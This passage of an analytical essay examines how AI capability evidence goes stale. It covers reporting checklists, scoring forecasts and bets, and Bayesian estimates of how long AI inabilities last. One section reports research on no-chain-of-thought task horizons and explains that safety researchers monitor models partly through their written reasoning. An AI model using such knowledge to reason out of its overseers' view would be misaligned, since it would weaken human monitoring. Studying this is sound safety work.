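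A report published on launch day has a model age of zero, but its conclusions may not be current. The evaluators may have tested an unfinished version for only a few days, leaving a wide elicitation gap.

### Distance from the truth

Gringras and Salahshoor raise an important objection to their own measure, which is that a paper can be far behind the frontier and still be right. Their audit did not repeat any of the studies on newer models, so it can't show that any of the conclusions were wrong. A newer model may have the same weakness as an old one, or the task may be so easy that both do it equally well. And a clinic that uses an older model needs evidence about that model.

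The objection is right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a large gap. But if a paper tested a weak model and reported what "AI" cannot do, the gap still leaves that conclusion unsupported, though not necessarily false.

Iacono sorts findings by how quickly they are likely to age. The order is a proposal that nobody has validated, but it fits the cases in this table fairly well:

| Kind of finding | How quickly it ages | Example |
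|---|---|---|
| Scores, rankings and claims that AI cannot do something | Fast, since one new model can be enough | The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months |
| The behaviour of a product, such as refusals, speed and cost | Fast, since any update can change it | The 37 suspected unannounced changes to models behind public endpoints |
| Patterns of error | It varies, and a pattern can outlast the score | Irrelevant details cost some early models up to 65 points, and still cost o1-preview 17 |
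| Effects on people and institutions | Often slowly | Beginners in the biology trial found videos more useful than any single model |

The biology trial doesn't fit neatly into the table. It measured an effect on people, and such findings should go out of date slowly, but its main result depends on how good the models' advice was, which can change with the next release. A finding about people lasts only if its cause lies mostly with the people, so readers can't judge how long to rely on it without knowing why the effect occurred.

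### Remedies and their costs

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject papers that omit any applicable item from a core of three: the exact model version, whether the claim is about the frontier or a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these items takes about two sentences. Only 36 of the 3,052 papers they could check (about 1.2%) reported every setting that applied.

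The core omits the test date, although missing dates are the main reason the audit's headline figure is so uncertain. A separate template for journals makes a missing date a ground for rejection, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two versions. The date takes only a few words to state, so it belongs in the core.

A checklist also needs someone to enforce it. Guidelines for clinical trials of AI already call for naming the version, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials in their sample gave enough detail to identify the system, compared with 83% of studies that compare models with each other. Naming the version also does not make the evidence more current. Testing the best models costs money, so Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for access. Otherwise, they warn, a few wealthy laboratories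 with close ties to industry may do most of the useful testing.

The easiest remedy, which Iacono recommends, is to name the model and the date in the finding itself, for example by writing that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 instead of that language models score 68%. This makes the sentence clumsier and the headline less exciting, which may be why authors avoid it. Iacono also suggests adding a short note when a journal accepts a paper, listing the relevant models released since the tests and the conclusions they might affect.

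Repeating the tests on a newer model gives the most information but takes the most work. Iacono thinks a full rerun after every release would be wasteful, and proposes that authors choose a small set of cases in advance, such as the hardest ones and those near the threshold for success, and try only these on the successor. They would add the new results with a date and leave the original ones in place. For a benchmark this may take an afternoon. But nobody has shown that a small set reliably predicts what a full rerun would find, and authors could, even unintentionally, pick cases that are unlikely to overturn their conclusion.

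Experiments with people are much harder to repeat. Another run of the biology trial would need a laboratory and about 150 beginners for eight weeks, and its results would again be months old when they appeared. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model during the study. The biology trial did something similar when it added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. That kept the evidence closer to the frontier, but the result is an average over several models and doesn't show how much any one of them helped.

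## How forecasts of AI capability are tested

Forecasters avoid the problem of ageing evidence by predicting what future systems will do, and by when. If a prediction is precise enough, anyone can check later whether it was right. This applies both to people who think AI is overhyped and to those who expect it to transform the economy.

### What a forecast has to specify

The forecast "AI will soon be good at mathematics" is too vague to score. A forecast that can be scored is "there is a 20% chance that the best score on the MATH benchmark will be above 30% on 30 June 2022," because it gives a date, a measure and a probability. Without the probability, readers couldn't tell a firm prediction from a guess.

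A forecast also needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. These are easy to get wrong. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) took 69.6% as the best MATH score at the end of June 2023. That August, a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. A reader asked why such results shouldn't count, since nothing in the question's text ruled them out. Someone who had helped collect the human scores for MATH replied that the problems assume no calculator, and that a comment on a related question had said so in early 2022. The rule is sensible because a program can try a thousand possible answers, but forecasters should be able to find it in the question itself.

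### Scoring one forecast and comparing two

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$(p-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On a benchmark of real-world questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports average scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5.

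Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p = q$. A forecaster who believes 60% but says 100% to sound confident can expect a score of 0.40 instead of 0.24.

Suppose that a sceptic gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of happening this year and an optimist gives it 60%:

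| Outcome | Sceptic's Brier score | Optimist's Brier score | Which forecast the outcome favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone happens | 0.81 | 0.16 | The optimist's, by 0.60/0.10 = 6 to 1 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.01 | 0.36 | The sceptic's, by 0.90/0.40 = 2.25 to 1 |

Someone who initially thought the two forecasts were equally likely to be right should give the optimist's an 86% chance of being right if the milestone happens, or the sceptic's a 69% chance if it doesn't. A missed deadline changes the probabilities less because the optimist had already allowed a 40% chance of it.

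If the questions are independent, their ratios multiply, so five successes at 6 to 1 each would favour the optimist by 7,776 to 1. But AI questions are rarely independent, because one new model can settle many of them. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. If one release reaches all five milestones, the evidence for the optimist may be little stronger than 6 to 1.

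### Short and long deadlines

Whether a forecast turns out too high or too low can depend on the exact deadline. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, commissioned forecasts of the best score on the MATH benchmark on 30 June 2022. The forecasters, most of them professionals, expected 12.7%, up from 6.9%. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), by Steinhardt, reports that a new result of 50.3% was released on the day of the deadline. The best score a day earlier was still about 7%, so with that deadline the same forecast would have been too high instead of far too low.

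Forecasts for the next year are useful because people can score them soon and learn from the mistakes. They are limited because they mostly concern benchmarks and other narrow measures. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Correct predictions about them may therefore be weak evidence about messier work.

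Short-term forecasts also do little to distinguish between people who disagree about the long run. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted about as accurately as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's coding scores but disagree about whether systems with those scores will lead to automated research.

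Long-range forecasts address the questions people care about, but the answers come too late to guide decisions. If an early date passes without the predicted event, that provides a little evidence in the meantime. For example, if one person gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 5%, its absence at the end of 2030 favours the second forecast by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1.

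The measure may change after a forecast is made. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category that April, which left the question without an answer. Epoch AI also corrected the final score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Question writers can reduce this problem by stating in advance how they will resolve a question if the owner of a benchmark corrects or withdraws it.

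### Forecasts that were too slow

Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU as well as MATH. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. A separate group, whom he had paid about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 50.3%. But progress was somewhat slower than forecast on recognising images altered to fool the model.

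Some forecasters adjusted after the first contest. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his predicted ranges. Forecasters on Metaculus did slightly better. The professionals from the first contest again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' forecast was 2.3% and the experts' was 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups did badly, with Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, but the result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, the ratio of their forecast to the superforecasters'.

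The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

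The forecast was clearly too low, but the result is weaker evidence about ability than it appears because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. A score of 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62%. When many models take a short test, the top score is also partly due to luck.

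In April 2026 the panel was asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That result already exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

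The expert forecast could still turn out about right even if the newest models can handle longer tasks, because METR's shortage of long tasks may keep it from publishing a higher estimate this year. The question would then resolve near 3 hours. The panel's median date for an 8-hour horizon, 2030, looks later than the trend implies. Even if horizons doubled only every 197 days, the slowest rate METR reported in January, going from 3.1 to 8 hours would take about nine months.

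*Think Fast*, a 2026 study, forecast how long a task models will be able to do without writing out any reasoning. Safety researchers care about this because they monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning. The study's horizons had doubled about half as fast as METR's, according to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The study's median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

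In September 2026, researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes is longer than the forecast for 2028.

The estimate depends heavily on an assumption, though. Astra scored close to the maximum on ten of the benchmarks, and the ordinary calculation gave 2.5 hours with almost no upper limit. So the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When a commenter asked what justified the zeros, the researchers conceded that the method wasn't very principled. However, the median horizon on the 16 benchmarks that still gave a usable result was only 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as the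 3 minutes the study had given GPT-5.5 overall.

Those 16 leave out most of the tests that were easy for Astra, so they probably understate its ability. The raw scores are more convincing. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 55% of a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. The 2028 forecast was very likely too slow, but measuring by how much will require longer tasks.

### The 2025 survey

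The survey that Epoch AI analysed covered many questions, so it gives a fairer picture of forecasting accuracy than any single wrong forecast. Most of the forecasters worked in AI or had studied it, and they expected fast progress. The starting scores below include o3's results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
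| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results quite well and revenue badly. Their starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a current one would have raised the typical forecast to $19.2 billion at most.

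The forecasters overestimated scores on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the test may be part of the reason. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because it believed only 5–10% were faulty, but OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in about 16%. Even so, the flaws can't fully explain why scores fell short of the forecast, since models can pass some of the flawed tasks and Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

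Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. These medians had an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by, but they show that correctly predicting test scores didn't help much with predicting what companies would conclude from them.

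### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. It includes many numerical predictions that can be checked. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

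The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For METR's 80% horizon, the pace was either 66% or 104% of the prediction, depending on which version of the prediction is used, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and did not match the group's own model.

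In August 2026 the group graded its predictions again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a pace of 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping old predictions, including those about the mid-2025 benchmarks. The group kept its least accurate prediction, which concerned a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, but wondered whether it had chosen the wrong measure.

The group also clarified that its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is reasonable to forecast, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because if a milestone doesn't arrive on time, scorers first have to decide whether a government or a company slowed development.

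Self-grading is better than no grading, and the group publishes its data. But a scenario describes one possible future without giving its probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. The scenario also differs from the forecast of Eli, one of the group's forecasters. His median date for an AI that could replace human coders was 2030, while the scenario put it in 2027. Treating the scenario as his forecast would penalize him for a prediction he didn't make.

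An older forecast was further off. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected, and he distinguishes Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training.

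The advice was bad. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts radiologists' average salary in 2025 at $571,000. But these figures don't directly test the prediction, because hospitals could still hire more radiologists, who also perform procedures and talk to patients, even if software were better than people at reading scans.

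AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Narrowing the claim is reasonable. Defending the direction without giving a date is much less useful, because the prediction can always be said to be yet to come true. His own hedge did allow for a later date, which *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton* calculates as November 2026. It treats that date as a test of whether deep learning can replace radiologists, which is again a bigger claim than that it can read images well.

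### The records of critics and optimists

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, makes more predictions with deadlines than most people on either side of the debate over AI capabilities. One prediction in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025) was that no single system would solve more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of that year. He counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*.

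If "high confidence" means 90%, his Brier score is about 0.06, which is excellent. But he didn't state a probability, he graded himself, and several of the predictions were easy. For instance, he predicted that the United States would continue to have very little AI regulation and that profits from AI models would be "modest or nonexistent", a phrase that leaves room for argument. A better test would compare his score with that of someone who predicts no change on every question. For 2026, he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

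Other predictions by Marcus have no deadline, so nobody can score them as correct. For example, Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025* reports Marcus's view that language models would never let agents do what their makers promised.

The prediction that "agents will join the workforce" is vague enough to be judged either a failure or a rough success. Newport criticizes the optimists who expected agents to take over office work in 2025, and describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu. The AI Futures Project counts the same year as roughly a success for its scenario, in which agents for everyday tasks struggle to find users while coding agents begin to change programming.

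A forecast by Yann LeCun, another prominent critic, is harder to score. *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an unsigned website, lists his 2023 statement that human-level AI is decades away and marks it as pending until about 2043. That date seems to come from interpreting "decades" as about 20 years. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, LeCun would clearly be wrong, but his forecast can't be confirmed for many years.

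In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, disputed the prediction and publicised an offer to bet $10 million against it. By the end of 2025, nothing had happened that most people would accept as fulfilling the prediction, but Musk could still dispute that it had failed because he had given a date but no criteria for judging it.

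Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions and finds three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. The scorecard also describes what evidence would change each verdict, so readers can check the grading.

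The annual State of AI Report has scored 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It doesn't give probabilities for them, so the 48% hit rate could reflect bold predictions or poor judgment.

In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about five of the ten. By mid-August it had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and it was far from being able to plan a wedding.

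One of the harder tasks was to write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. AI systems had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that AI couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write such a paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics and calls the prediction beaten "in spirit". But she had specified a paper, so a strict judge would not yet count the prediction as beaten.

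She thinks milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she expected. The count so far is consistent with that rate, but also with others. She had two AI models help with the scoring, and they initially gave different results for the birthday party.

### Bets

Both sides of a bet must agree on the criteria for settling it, and the stakes show roughly how confident each side must be. Someone who risks $a$ to win $b$ breaks even on average if the chance of winning is $a/(a+b)$.

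| Bet | Who bets that it will happen | Stakes for and against | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Miles Brundage, against Gary Marcus | $20,000 and $2,000 | 91% |
| US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033 | William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, against Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | $60,000 and $240,000 | 20% |
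| The AI market crashes by the end of 2026 | Remmelt, against a different Marcus | $5,000 and $25,000 | 17% |

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's bet, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, uses tasks from two essays in which Marcus proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans. A panel of judges will decide the winner, and the loser will give the money to a charity the winner chooses. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, accepted terms that make sense only if he is very confident or doesn't mind losing the money. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Much has changed since then, so that figure is mainly useful as a record of what people expected.

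MacAskill and his partners can take the growth bet while thinking explosive growth unlikely, as long as they put its chance above 20%. They might want a higher chance than that, because winning $240,000 would probably matter less to them in a world that had suddenly become much richer. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound after a deep recession wouldn't count.

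A bet's criteria can fail to match the question it is meant to settle. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus count it as a crash if at least two of three things happen: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $20 billion. AI shares could lose most of their value without meeting these criteria.

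Bets can also become lopsided before they end. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes how Matthew Barnett and a colleague, Tamay, offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would happen by January 2026. The milestones included scoring above 80% on every task in MMLU and above 90% on MATH, explicitly without a calculator. By February 2025, a play-money market put their chance of winning at 8%.

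### Dated milestones and "AGI"

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because people who disagree about AI often can't agree on whether AGI has arrived, though they usually agree on whether a system won gold at a particular contest. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same results describes it as the first commercial system to outperform the top human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A system slightly better than 90% of professionals at everything, but worse than the best of them, might meet the first definition and fail the second. A system that beat the best people but cost ten times as much as human labour would meet only the second.

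The institute leaves the decision about whether AGI exists to its panellists, and asks for the chance that most of them will agree before 2100 that it does. The median expert puts the chance at 80% and the date, if it happens, at 2050. Superforecasters put the date at 2047. Relying on the panel's judgement provides a way to resolve the question, but it also makes the forecast partly a prediction of the panellists' opinions.

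The Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly presented 23% as the probability that experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had actually asked what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. If every expert were 77% sure that progress would be slower, they might expect almost nobody to choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

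Differences in definition can't explain all of the disagreement. The 2025 survey asked about machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, apparently including physical work. That is more demanding than either of the institute's definitions, yet half the respondents expected it by 2030. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, so the choice of respondents may have affected the results more than the wording of the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts who had answered the same questions, and the other half from each expert's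 own uncertainty.

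## How to weigh evidence about systems that keep changing

Forecasters who have read the same test results can still make predictions that are decades apart, partly because they disagree about how much a result should change their minds and how long they can rely on it. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, shows which numbers matter most in these disputes, but it can't settle them by itself because it requires numbers that nobody has measured.

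### What one failure is worth

In its odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

where $H$ is a claim, $\neg H$ is its denial and $E$ is new evidence. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false.

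Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the best current system can do X, so the odds are 1 to 1. (All figures here are illustrative.) A tester tries the system and it fails. A system that can't do X would certainly fail, but one that can might also fail, say 10% of the time, because the prompt was poor or the harness lacked a tool. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, the odds fall to 1 to 10, and the probability that the system can do X falls to 9%. If a capable system would fail this test 40% of the time, the odds fall only to 2 to 5, and the probability is 29%.

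The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the test's miss rate, the chance that it fails to detect an ability the system has. A study with no obvious mistake could still have a high miss rate, because small shortfalls compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate what happens when a study falls slightly short on nine separate settings. If each shortfall leaves 95% of the system's performance, 63% remains overall, and if each leaves 90%, 39% remains. They admit that real settings interact, so the calculation is only a rough guide, and lost performance is not the same as a miss rate.

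Repeating the test helps only if the runs can fail for different reasons. If the test misses a capability 40% of the time when the system has it, three independent failures would lower a 50% estimate that the system has the capability to 6%.

### The same failure nine months later

Nine months on, the best system is probably a new one. To use the old result, the reader has to assume something about how quickly inabilities disappear. Suppose that half of them vanish within a year, at a steady rate, and that the best systems don't lose abilities they have gained. In nine months, $1-0.5^{0.75}$ or about 41% of inabilities would vanish. The 9% then becomes

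$$0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.41 \approx 0.46$$

The table gives the probability that the best system can do X under each assumption:

| | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the failed test | 9% | 29% |
| Nine months later, if half of inabilities vanish within a year | 46% | 58% |
| Nine months later, if half vanish within four years | 20% | 37% |

Using the good test instead of the poor one changed the answer by 20 percentage points when the result was new. With the one-year half-life, it changes the answer by only 12 points after nine months, while switching from one half-life to the other changes it by 21 to 26 points. When people argue about whether an old study used the right prompt, the choice of half-life often matters more.

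The old failure is still useful evidence, though. Without any test, the same person's estimate would have risen from 50% to 70% over the nine months at the faster rate. With the failure on the good test, it is 24 points lower.

It also matters whether anyone has kept trying X since. If X is a famous challenge and a success would have had an 80% chance of being reported by now, nine months without a report lowers the 46% to about 15%. If X is a dull task that one research group tested once, the lack of a report is almost no evidence.

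### Estimating the half-life

The most direct method is to list things AI couldn't do on some date and count how many it can do later. If a share $f$ of the list falls in time $t$, and the rate is steady, the half-life is

$$\frac{t \ln 2}{-\ln(1-f)}$$

Ajeya Cotra's ten milestones for 2026 are one such list. After about seven months, AI had reached two or three of them, which implies a half-life of about 22 months if it was two or 14 months if it was three. But ten items is a small sample, and the odds Cotra gave meant that she expected AI to reach half of them within the year. If she forecasts well, a list built this way will give a half-life of about a year no matter how long AI's inabilities last in general.

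Another method considers how far the task is beyond what systems can do now. If a task takes an expert eight hours and the leading 50% time horizon is two hours, the horizon has to double twice to reach it. Two doublings take about 6 months at METR's fastest reported rate and 13 months at its slowest. This method is better than using a single half-life for everything, but it works only for tasks similar to the ones METR uses.

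Estimates of AI capability depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) looks at software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas and whose results a system can easily check for itself. The author guessed that the 50% time horizon on these was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times. He had previously expected a factor of about four. On such tasks a system can write its own tests and keep repairing its work until the tests pass, so a bad decision along the way seldom ruins the result. Judgement about choices with no obvious answer seemed to be improving much more slowly.

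These are one researcher's estimates, based partly on runs he chose not to describe in detail. Still, they are a good reason to assume that the claim "AI can't write this program" will become outdated quickly, and that "AI can't tell which research idea is worth pursuing" will take longer to do so.

How long an inability has lasted is also evidence of how long it will last. Suppose a reader thinks half-lives of one year and four years are equally likely for some inability, and the latest systems still show it after two years. The chance of it lasting that long was 25% with a one-year half-life and 71% with a four-year half-life, so the four-year half-life is now 74% likely. This reasoning works only if somebody has tested the latest systems, because repeated citations of a two-year-old paper don't show that the inability has lasted.

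### The argument from past reversals

Many people skip all this and point to history. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People have often said that AI cannot do some task, and AI usually did it within a few years.
2. The latest claim of this sort is like the earlier ones.
3. AI will keep improving about as fast as it has.
4. So the latest claim will probably be overturned soon, and people should discount it now.

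In the example's terms, this is an argument for a short half-life. It has some force, since scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath rose from near zero to near the maximum in little over a year. But each premise is weaker than it seems.

Premise 1 relies on memory, and people hear more about AI's successes than its continued failures. When a system does something that critics had called impossible, its developer announces it and newspapers report it. Developers rarely announce that AI still can't do something, such as plan a wedding. A fair count would include only claims that people wrote down and dated before anyone knew the outcome, but lists of such claims are rare and short.

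Benchmarks are a biased sample of the tasks that AI can't do. A benchmark is most useful to developers if models do badly on it now but might do well soon, because a test on which every model scores zero for years can't rank them. Suppose there are 100 tasks that AI can't do, of which 30 are nearly within reach. Over the next year, AI masters 20 of those 30 and 5 of the other 70, or 25% overall. Anyone who looks only at benchmarks built around the 30 will see a rate of 67%, which is far too high for the other 70, where the rate is about 7%.

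As for premise 3, trends can slow, especially one that depends on companies spending ever more on computing power, but it is hard to predict when. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) recalls an argument that circulated from about 2018 to 2021. OpenAI had said that the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, the argument went, a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the trend had to stop and, unless AGI came first, an AI winter would follow. According to the commenter, the doubling time was closer to six to ten months. The limit was real, but people expected to hit it much too soon because they had measured the trend wrongly.

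Anyone weighing this evidence must also choose which history to use, called the reference class. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one sceptic points out that Elon Musk said nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away. The same comment says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described something like AGI as two to three years off, and still gave the same estimate 20 months later. A claim such as "AI can't run a laboratory without supervision" belongs both to "things critics said AI couldn't do" and to "things executives said AI would soon do", and these two reference classes suggest very different half-lives.

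Working out the answer for each plausible class and treating the spread as uncertainty is more honest than picking whichever class supports the conclusion one already holds. Someone who finds the one-year and four-year half-lives equally plausible would put the result of the good test at about 33% after nine months, halfway between 20% and 46%.

The argument is still a reason not to repeat an old failure as if it were current. But it isn't evidence that a claim of inability was false when somebody made it, and because it applies equally to every such claim, we can't use it to tell which ones will stay true.

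### Failures with a known cause

Critics can reply better by explaining why a system fails than by disputing the history. If a failure comes from the way systems are built, it should last as long as developers keep building them that way. Such an explanation supports a long half-life only if the critic is right that the proposed feature causes the failure, that future systems will share the feature, and that more data, a better harness or extra reasoning won't compensate for it.

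The cause is the easiest of these to test. If the suspected feature causes the failure, researchers should be able to eliminate the failure by removing only that feature, but not by keeping it and improving everything else. The explanation should also fit the evidence better than rival explanations, ideally by predicting a pattern of errors that they don't.

Confidence in the mechanism then affects the estimate of the half-life. Suppose the half-life is four years if the mechanism is correct and one year if it isn't. Someone 80% sure of the mechanism would put the nine-month-old result of the good test at 25%, and someone only 30% sure would put it at 38%.

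### The reversal curse

One mechanism that has held up well explains the reversal curse, in which a model trained on the statement that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce each token based on the ones before it. A model trained only on text that names Alice first may be unable to retrieve her name when given Bob's, or it may never have learned that if Bob is Alice's husband, Alice is Bob's wife.

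Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tried to separate the two explanations. They trained small models from scratch on generated text about invented people with invented names, so the models couldn't have learned the facts elsewhere. With enough examples, the models could read that one unfamiliar person was another's father and complete the sentence saying whose son the other was with about 95% accuracy, which showed that they had learned how the relations fit together.

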